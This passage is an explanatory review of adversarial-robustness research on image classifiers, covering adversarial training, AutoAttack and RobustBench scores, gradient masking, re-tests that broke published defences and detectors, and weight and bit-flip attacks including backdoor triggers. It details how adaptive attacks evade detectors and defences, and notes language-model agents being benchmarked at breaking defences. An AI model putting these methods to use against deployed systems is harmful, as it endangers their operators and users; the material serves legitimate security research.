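The network also has to be large enough. On MNIST, a very small network could learn to read ordinary digits, but under PGD training it gave every image the same label. Versions with more filters did learn. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that the boundary between classes now has to go around a whole box of permitted changes for each image, so it must be more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves.

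### How stronger attacks lowered the first scores

In their main 2017 experiments, Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3, and a CIFAR-10 network against 7 steps at 8/255. They then attacked both networks with increasing effort.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy at 0.3 | CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
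| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Undefended networks scored close to zero on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of attack, so 45.8% was a large improvement. Accuracy was higher on MNIST, but it fell as the attack used more computation. The one-step attack caused errors on 4.4% of the digits, while an attack that computed 2,000 gradients per digit caused errors on 10.7%. With 20 restarts, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 caused errors on another 1.1% of digits, so a longer attack would probably have caused more.

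The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy also depended on which network the adversarial images were made against. It was 64.2% on images made against a separately trained copy, but 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images, on those made against an ordinary, undefended network of the same design. Testing it only with images from undefended networks would have made it seem almost immune.

### AutoAttack

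PGD has several settings, and a researcher who chooses them badly will overestimate the robustness of their defence. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and the tester supplies only the network, the images, the norm and the budget.

1. *APGD with the cross-entropy loss* is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If the loss has stopped rising, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far.
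2. *APGD with the DLR loss* uses the same search with a different objective and aims at each wrong label in turn.
3. *FAB* looks for the smallest successful change. Like DeepFool, it steps towards a linear approximation of the boundary, but it also keeps pulling the image back towards the original. The attack counts as a success if the distance is within the budget.
4. *Square Attack* is the random search that needs only the network's scores.

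The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, deals with networks whose loss is too flat for PGD. In its untargeted form, it is

$$-\,\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the top three logits are 10, 7 and 4 and the first belongs to the correct class, the DLR loss is $-3/6=-0.5$. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the label and the DLR loss unchanged. But the probability of the correct class is then so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the slope of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero.

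An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a network labelled 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. APGD with cross-entropy fooled it on 19 of those, and APGD with DLR fooled it on one of the remaining 27, leaving a robust accuracy of 52%. A simple PGD attack from another software library left 58%. On the full test set, the same network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 59.53%, so 50 images are too few for a reliable score.

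According to Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered almost all of the original scores when Croce and Hein re-tested published defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, reports that the re-test covered more than 50 networks and reduced scores by over 10 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost comparatively little. RobustBench lists it at 44.04%, less than two points below its 20-step PGD result from 2017.

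### What RobustBench admits

A fixed set of attacks works well only on networks that those attacks can handle. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three kinds of defence from RobustBench:

- Classifiers whose gradient with respect to the image is zero. Rounding the pixel values coarsely has this effect, because a tiny change to a pixel then makes no difference to the output.
- Classifiers that make random choices while labelling an image. The gradient then varies from one run to the next, and an attacker has to average over many runs.
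- Classifiers that run an optimisation of their own on each image before labelling it, which makes the gradient expensive to compute.

Defences like these often make gradients harder to use without making the network much more robust. Croce and colleagues make an exception for those with a mathematical guarantee. Because of the restrictions, a defence missing from RobustBench's rankings isn't necessarily a bad one.

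AutoAttack's attacks are public, so a defence can also end up fitted to them, intentionally or not. RobustBench therefore accepts results from adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence, and ranks each network by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. MeanSparse, for example, modifies an already trained network so that it ignores small variations in its internal values. The best MeanSparse network had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack that replaced the missing slopes with a smooth approximation cut this to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. *VanillaBench* still calls it the most robust CIFAR-10 network, based on the 75.28% figure.

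### What raised the CIFAR-10 score

The first large gain came from TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It separates accuracy from stability:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, $D$ measures how much an attack changes the network's probabilities, whether or not the label was right before the attack. The constant $\beta$ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

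TRADES reached 53.08% under AutoAttack, nine points above the network of Mądry and colleagues. The new loss may not account for the whole gain. Adversarially trained networks overfit badly if training goes on too long, and a 2020 paper reached 53.42% by stopping early, although with a wider network.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) traces the best scores among networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. After early stopping, the record rose to 57.20% in 2020 and then to 60.07% with better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Huang changed the network's architecture and reached 61.10% with 147 million parameters, compared with 267 million for the previous leader. Another line of work attacked the weights as well as the images during training and reached 56.17%.

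More training images raised the scores further. Several pairs of networks on RobustBench show how large these gains are. Most of these networks are WideResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks whose names give the number of layers and then the width.

| What changed | First network | Second network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra images, same paper (2020) | WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 only | WideResNet-70-16, with extra images | 57.14% → 65.87% |
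| Larger network, same paper (2021) | ResNet-18, 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16, 100 million synthetic images | 58.50% → 66.10% |
| Better synthetic images (2021 to 2023) | WideResNet-70-16, 100 million | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million | 66.10% → 70.69% |
| More images and a larger network (2023 to 2024) | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million | 70.69% → 73.71% |

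In the third row, half as many synthetic images gave a better result, which suggests that their quality matters at least as much as their number. However, the row compares two different papers, so other training details may have contributed. The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures.

The first and last rows of the table cover convolutional networks, which dominated small-image robustness for years. A *vision transformer* instead cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others, and it needs a lot of data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one on CIFAR-10 alone and got 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With nine synthetic images for every real one, the same design reached 94.40% and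 73.77%.

Wu and colleagues' best network, the larger of their two transformers, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack after 10,000 epochs (passes through a training set's worth of images), but much of the gain came from longer training. When both were trained for 2,000 epochs, the smaller transformer scored 71.31% and a WideResNet-70-16, which needs nearly twice as much computation per image, scored 70.69%. Wu and colleagues also had to replace the usual training algorithm, with which the smaller transformer reached only 75.06% clean accuracy.

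### The best scores in 2026

In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at 8/255 was the WideResNet-94-16, with 73.71% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, found no entries dated later than 2024, so the leaderboard no longer includes every result. Its April table doesn't include the transformers of Wu and colleagues, for example. Wu and colleagues claim a lead of 3.9 points over the previous best, but they compare their transformers with a network at 71.07%. Their lead over the WideResNet-94-16 is about 1.3 points.

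| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 74.97% | 95.76% | Vision transformer | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | WideResNet-70-16 | RobustBench leader cited by Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 86.06% | 97.00% | Vision transformer | Wu and colleagues |
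| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 89.3% | 98.8% | Small convolutional network | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 |

The two transformer scores come from the researchers' own runs of AutoAttack. These scores are weaker evidence than a RobustBench entry that outsiders have had two years to attack, though the MeanSparse case shows that a listed AutoAttack score can fall too. The best L2 entry in Croce and colleagues' table in late 2020 had 80.53% robust accuracy, so progress has been slower for the L2 budget than at 8/255.

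RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard, so the 89.3% is a historical reference point, not a record. Because it was measured with PGD alone, it isn't directly comparable with the AutoAttack scores for CIFAR-10.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

The WideResNet-94-16 came out of a study of how far more computation could take adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. They used seven sets of images of different quality. To these results they fitted curves of the form

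$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. In one version of the fit, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

According to the curves, earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images for the amount of computation they used. A network with 79 million parameters, trained for longer, then reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for a network with 267 million parameters trained with the same amount of computation.

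Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and synthetic images as good as real ones. They estimate that reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, while their best network took a little over $10^{21}$. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates by a factor of roughly a billion from a single family of networks and one way of training them. Two different versions of the fit give similar values for $E$, which lends some support to the predicted plateau.

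To find out why there is a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled every image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

On average, people did about 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals. If they had labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole set would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

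Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had changed the image to show a recognisable object of the wrong class. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

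Three raters from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that people sometimes misread the originals. The exact number of invalid images would probably change with other raters. The drop in accuracy from original to altered images is harder to dismiss, since it was at least 21% for every rater.

### What this means for a budget of 8/255

The distances between photographs suggested that 8/255 was a cautious limit, but they only show that a change of that size can't turn one existing photograph into another of a different class. An attack can still make a horse look like a dog by creating an image that resembles no photograph in the dataset.

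For such an image, "horse" is no longer clearly the right answer, and robust accuracy counts a network as wrong for giving the label a person would give. If no classifier can be expected to get the 727 invalid images right, the highest reasonable score is about 92.7% rather than 100%. Leaving those images out raises the best network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, which is still well below the estimated 96.46% for people.

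The ceiling could be too low, because a network can raise its score by giving an ambiguous image its original label by luck. It could also be too high, because the raters saw only images that fooled one network, and a different attack could make some of the other 7,371 unrecognisable.

This matters mainly for the most robust networks. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that images made against a robust network mislead people more easily than images made against an ordinary one. An undefended network fails at much smaller budgets, with changes that people usually don't notice, so its near-zero score at 8/255 doesn't depend on invalid images.

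### The cost in accuracy and computation

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary classifiers do, but how many more depends on which ordinary classifier is used for comparison. *VanillaBench* compared RobustBench's networks with both the best ordinary classifier for the same dataset and one with the same or a similar architecture.

| CIFAR-10 networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary classifier | Gap to a similar architecture |
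|---|---|---|---|
| All 98 trained for L-infinity 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.01 points | 7.59 points |
| All 20 trained for L2 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.71 points | 3.50 points |

Comparing networks with similar architectures isolates the effect of adversarial training better than comparing against the best ordinary classifier, whose accuracy may come from a newer design. More than half of the matches for 8/255 are approximate, but the exact matches alone give nearly the same gap, 7.92 points. The comparison still favors the robust networks, because many of them were trained on millions of extra images.

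The ten most robust networks at 8/255 have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, well above the average for all 98. So clean and robust accuracy have risen together over the years, as they did when Wu and colleagues added synthetic images. With the data and architecture fixed, there is still a trade-off between them. When Wu and colleagues raised the TRADES constant $\beta$, which sets the weight on stability, from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed within about half a point of 71%. Some researchers instead combine a robust network with an ordinary one. One such pair on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 95.23% and an accuracy of 68.06% under attack.

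Training a network to resist attacks takes a lot of compute because every batch needs its own attack. Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for a training step with a 10-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step, and the need for large networks and huge synthetic datasets raises the total further. Wu and colleagues report that their larger transformer processed 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second on a cluster of Google's TPU processors. At that rate, the 10,000 epochs, each with 50,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, would have taken about 43 hours.

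### Changes that the training did not cover

Adversarial training protects a network against the changes it trained on, but the protection can end abruptly. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with perturbations larger than the 0.3 used in training, its accuracy dropped sharply just past that value. Larger perturbations are also hard to resist in general. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD training, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

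A network trained against L∞ changes of up to 8/255 has not been trained on some of the changes that an L2 attack can make. Under the usual L2 limit of 0.5, an attacker who leaves every other colour value unchanged can move a single one by 0.5, about 16 times as far as 8/255 allows.

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues seemed to resist L2 changes well, keeping quite good accuracy under PGD even at a length of 4.5, where the changes could confuse a person. But PGD probably missed many successful changes. On a different MNIST network trained against L-infinity changes, σ-zero succeeded by changing a median of only nine pixels, which can't produce an L2 length above 3 however much each pixel changes.

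*Auto-ART* tested ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for L-infinity and reports that robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst of several norms, usually L1. A drop is plausible, but its size is uncertain. *Auto-ART* lists one network at 71.07% for 8/255, while RobustBench lists 63.35% for the largest network from the paper that network came from. The average drop also depends heavily on the budget chosen for each norm.

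Networks trained to resist attacks can also do worse than ordinary ones on changes that no attacker chose. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an especially bad case for them, as adversarial training improves accuracy when averaged over many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

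## Re-tests of defences that had reported success

Attackers have tried to break adversarial training for years and have lowered its scores only modestly. Most other defences have done much worse under re-testing. In a re-test, a second team takes the published defence, keeps the budget its developers chose, and designs an adaptive attack around how the defence works.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

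PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attacks use gradients to find adversarial examples. If a defence makes the gradients useless, which is called *gradient masking*, these attacks fail even though adversarial examples may be as close to the original image as before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause gradient masking and a remedy for each.

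- *Shattered gradients.* Some step in the defence, such as rounding, has no useful slope. The attacker runs the image through the whole defence as usual, but computes the gradient as if that step were a smooth function with a similar output. If the step $g$ only cleans up the image, so that $g(x)\approx x$, the attacker can skip it when computing the gradient and use the slope of $f$ at the cleaned image.
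- *Stochastic gradients.* If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over $n$ runs, $\frac1n\sum_{i}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$, where $t_i$ is the random transformation in run $i$.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients.* The defence passes the image through a network many times in a row, which multiplies many slopes together. A hundred slopes of 0.5 multiply to about $10^{-30}$. The attacker can search only among images that the repeated step would leave unchanged, and so avoid computing its gradient.

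Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

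Each sign means that the gradient attack has missed adversarial images it should have found. Even an undefended network can show one of these signs. Images made by attacking a copy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network fooled the original more often than a direct attack did. A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs.

### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and others proposed *defensive distillation*, which trains a network in two rounds:

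1. Train a first network, dividing its logits by a constant $T$, the *temperature*, before turning them into probabilities: $p_i=e^{Z_i/T}/\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}$.
2. Record the probabilities it gives each training image, such as 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by $T$.
4. Use the second network with $T=1$.

The softer labels were supposed to remove blind spots by reducing overfitting. On MNIST, the saliency-map attack succeeded 91% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 0.5% at a temperature of 100.

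Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced this to the size of the logits. During training, the network compensates for the division by $T$ by producing logits about $T$ times as large. At $T=100$, their absolute values added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Step 4 removes the division, but the logits stay large. If the correct class would normally lead by 10, it now leads by 1,000, and the runner-up's probability is about $10^{-434}$, which the computer rounds to zero. The slope of the loss then also becomes zero, but the labels stay the same, so this scaling does not remove adversarial examples.

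The saliency-map attack can avoid the rounding by using logits instead of probabilities, but it then fails because it treats every change in a logit as equally important. Raising a class's logit from −100 to −90 has no practical effect on the prediction, yet the attack can reject a good pixel because it slightly raises the logit of such a class. Larger logits make this problem worse.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack with small changes: they divided the logits by $T$ again, took gradients of the resulting probabilities, and scored single pixels by $\alpha-\beta$ instead of scoring pairs by $-\alpha\beta$. The attack then reached the chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image by their count. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They had tuned the attack to the distilled network, so these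 results don't prove that distillation makes a network easier to fool.

In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner's three minimum-distance attacks succeeded against distilled networks on every image of both datasets. The average distances for a randomly chosen target label were as follows.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
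| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost nothing. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the average L2 distance rose by about 80%, to 0.60. Spread evenly over the image, however, that distance would change each pixel value by less than 3 steps out of 255. For the easiest label, the average distance was 0.36, well within the customary budget of 0.5.

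The temperature experiment is stronger evidence of masking. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As the temperature rose, the success rate of the saliency-map attack fell quickly, as the original researchers had found. But the average distance found by the L2 attack had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. Adversarial examples from an undefended network also transferred to a distilled one nearly every time, if the attacker pushed them far enough past the decision boundary. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$, and they couldn't explain why.

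### Detectors that look for altered images

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detection methods from seven papers and evaded them all. Six were much less effective than their developers had believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five gave no added robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

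The original tests had often used weak attacks. One CIFAR-10 detector, which takes a network's internal values as input, detected 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81% of examples from their L2 attack, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. An attack tailored to the detector evaded it with an average L2 change of 0.227, compared with 0.169 when the network had no detector.

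Results on MNIST sometimes came from quirks of the dataset. One detector relied on a statistical difference between real and altered digits that came from the border pixels. These are almost always black in real digits, and the attacks had brightened them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another method scored how closely the network's internal values for an image resembled those for training images with the same label. On MNIST, evading this method raised the average distance between the original and altered images from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin noticing the changes. On CIFAR-10, the altered image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

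Attacks used in re-tests could also fail at first. One detector ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack tailored to this detector left 60% of its examples detectable because they had chosen a loss that was hard to optimise, so the detector would have seemed to work if they had stopped there.

A later detector exploited two habits of standard attacks: the high confidence that PGD produces in the wrong label, and the closeness of minimum-distance examples to the boundary, where a little noise changes the label back. The detector's developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, avoided both habits by copying the logits of a real image $x_t$ from another class:

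$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|Z(x+\delta)-Z(x_t)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The detector caught at most 17% of these examples. When the attack also averaged over the detector's random noise, it fooled the classifier every time and was never detected.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences that were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely. They partly defeated the seventh, an MNIST defence, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time.

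Thermometer encoding shows how masking can look like robustness. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to the pixel usually leave the row the same, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against pixel changes of up to 0.031. In their own tests, images made against a different network cut accuracy to 67%, lower than their white-box attack did, which was a warning sign of masking. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden steps with ramps when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell from a reported 50% to 0%.

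*PixelDefend* altered each image to make it more likely under a generative model, and then classified the result. Its reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% in the re-test. Another defence randomly switched off parts of the network. Its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step, and an attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Both defences that did not mask gradients were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, close to its published score. The other defence's published score was only 16% at half the usual budget, and the re-test gave 15%. The study covered every eligible defence at the conference, so its count of seven out of nine is a fairer estimate of how common masking was than a count from hand-picked cases would be.

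### Thirteen defences that came after the warning

By 2020, most developers were testing their defences with their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and their attacks lowered the accuracy or raised the evasion rate of every one. They didn't choose the defences at random, so this result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. The developers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and the developers of the thirteenth didn't reply. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results.

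| Defence | L-infinity budget | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | about 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
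| Adversarially trained detectors, used as a classifier | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

*k-winners-take-all* keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient at any one point is almost useless. To attack it, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each of 100 steps, or two million gradients per image.

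The ensemble with error-correcting codes combines several networks, each trained on a different two-way split of the classes. Its developers argued that it didn't mask gradients because accuracy fell as the budget grew. But it scored nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier can beat chance. The code took a logarithm of values extremely close to 0 or 1, which made the gradients unstable. Removing that step and using a better loss brought accuracy below 20%, and restarts and separate attacks on each wrong label lowered it further.

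The diverse ensemble fell to little more than persistence. Its developers had run PGD for only ten steps.

| Change to the attack, each added to the last | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack that moves along the boundary | 5% |
| Several attempts with the second attack | 0% |

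Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so a tester who checked only for convergence would have stopped at 10%. A low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak, whereas a high one is solid evidence because anyone can check the altered images. The near-zero accuracy of undefended networks is therefore a safer baseline than the score of a new defence. The same caution applies to parameter attacks that use gradients to choose which bits to flip.

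Masking can undo the benefit of adversarial training, because it weakens the attack used in training. This probably explains why thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training scored 30%, while adversarial training alone scored 47%. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, scored 32% with adversarial training. The same network design scores over 40% with adversarial training alone.

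Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's reconstruction step and attacked the underlying network, which had no adversarial training. They couldn't push its accuracy below 10%, so training on damaged images seems to have helped slightly. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others before labelling it, added almost nothing to a network that already scored 42.5%. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone would lower the scores of the adversarially trained detectors much further, because doubling the number of steps and adding restarts improved the attack by only about one point.

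### Purifying images with diffusion models

Later defences revived PixelDefend's idea, using diffusion models to clean each image before a classifier labels it. *Auto-ART* cites a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues, who found that the robustness of these defences collapses when the attacker computes the gradient through the diffusion model correctly and samples enough of its random choices. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies didn't prevent this. Earlier tests had often cleaned each image only once, so their results depended on chance as well as the strength of the defence. A second group independently reached the same conclusion.

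Adversarial training can mask gradients too. *Auto-ART* also cites work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES can do so at certain settings of the batch size, learning rate and $\beta$.

### How far testing can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. A defence's score under adaptive attack therefore depends on the attacker's skill and patience, so networks that faced different attacks can't be ranked fairly. A fixed suite such as AutoAttack, by contrast, gives every network the same test.

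Fixed attack suites handle common mistakes well, such as using too few steps or a loss that breaks when the logits are large. AutoAttack would probably have exposed defensive distillation, because its DLR loss ignores the scale of the logits and Square Attack needs no gradients. But it isn't designed to fool a classifier and a separate detector at once, and it has no way to identify which part of a complicated defence to target. It can also miss adversarial examples on defences within its scope. *Auto-ART* cites a later attack, designed for losses in which one term dominates another, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

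The tool in *Auto-ART* checks for masked gradients before running the computationally intensive attacks. Its developer reports that 92% of the networks it flagged did have masked gradients. This figure doesn't measure how many cases of masking the tool missed.

Language-model agents might be able to adapt attacks to specific defences. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Nicholas Carlini and others, tests whether they can break published defences. According to *Auto-ART*, the best agent succeeded on 75% of tasks written as exercises but only 13% of those using researchers' real code. A stronger language model succeeded on 54% and 21%, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real defences. Newer models may do considerably better, but with success rates this low on real code, a defence that survives an agent's attack could easily fall to a human expert.

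## Simulated attacks on the weights of the same kinds of network

Most researchers who study parameter attacks work entirely in software. They load a trained network, change some of its parameters and run the test images through the altered copy. They assume that an attacker could make every change they choose, whether or not a real memory chip would allow it. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker set any parameter to any value the number format can hold, and *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker flip any bit.

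Some attackers want only to destroy the network's accuracy. Others want the network to mislabel certain images and work normally on the rest, so that nobody notices. Others want to install a *backdoor*, which makes the network give the attacker's label whenever an image contains a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. Changing the weights can also affect how the network labels other images, a problem that input attackers never face because altering one image has no effect on any other. Researchers who study the stealthier attacks therefore report the remaining accuracy on other images, along with the success rate and the size of the change.

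### Raising one bias

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, introduced two attacks that later researchers still use for comparison. Their *single bias attack* changes one number in the network. It is easiest to follow in the last layer, which computes a logit for each class,

$$Z_i(x)=w_i\cdot h(x)+b_i,$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of outputs from the layer before, $w_i$ the weights of class $i$ and $b_i$ its bias. The bias doesn't multiply anything that depends on the image. If the attacker raises $b_t$ by $c$, the logit of class $t$ rises by $c$ for every image and the other logits stay where they were. An image then gets the label $t$ whenever

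$$c>\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x)-Z_t(x).$$

The right-hand side is the lead of the strongest rival, the same quantity that Carlini and Wagner's attack reduces by changing pixels.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 9 for "cat", its highest, and 2 for "frog". Raising the "frog" bias by 8 lifts the "frog" logit to 10, so the network classifies the photograph as a frog. It also classifies as a frog every other image on which "frog" trailed the top class by less than 8. The more confident the network was about the chosen image, the larger the increase has to be, and the more of the other images the network gets wrong.

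If $c$ is larger than the biggest lead in the whole test set, the network labels everything "frog" and its accuracy drops to 10%. This works on any network with biases in its last layer, so an attacker who can change parameters by any amount only needs to change one to destroy accuracy. The number of parameters an attacker must change is therefore not a measure of such a network's robustness unless the experimenter also limits the size of each change.

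According to *SNIFF* (2020), the attacker can also change a bias in a hidden layer, but only if the layer uses ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) or a similar function. This is probably because a ReLU output can grow without limit, while a sigmoid output never exceeds 1. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) adds that the change to a hidden bias has to be severe, and that Liu and colleagues didn't test either of their attacks with real hardware faults.

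### The gradient descent attack

Liu and colleagues' other method, the *gradient descent attack*, spreads the change over many parameters in order to do less damage elsewhere. *SNIFF* compares it to the fast gradient sign method, applied to the parameters instead of the pixels. Zhao and colleagues describe how it then shrinks the change. Put together, the attack goes roughly like this:

1. Pick an image and a wrong label for it.
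2. Follow the gradient with respect to the parameters until the network gives the image that label.
3. Set the smallest of the changes back to zero and check that the image still gets the wrong label.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more changes can go.

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack removes pixels in much the same way. Altering fewer parameters is meant to keep the network's behavior on other images closer to the original's, but the attacker does not check this and uses no images other than the one under attack.

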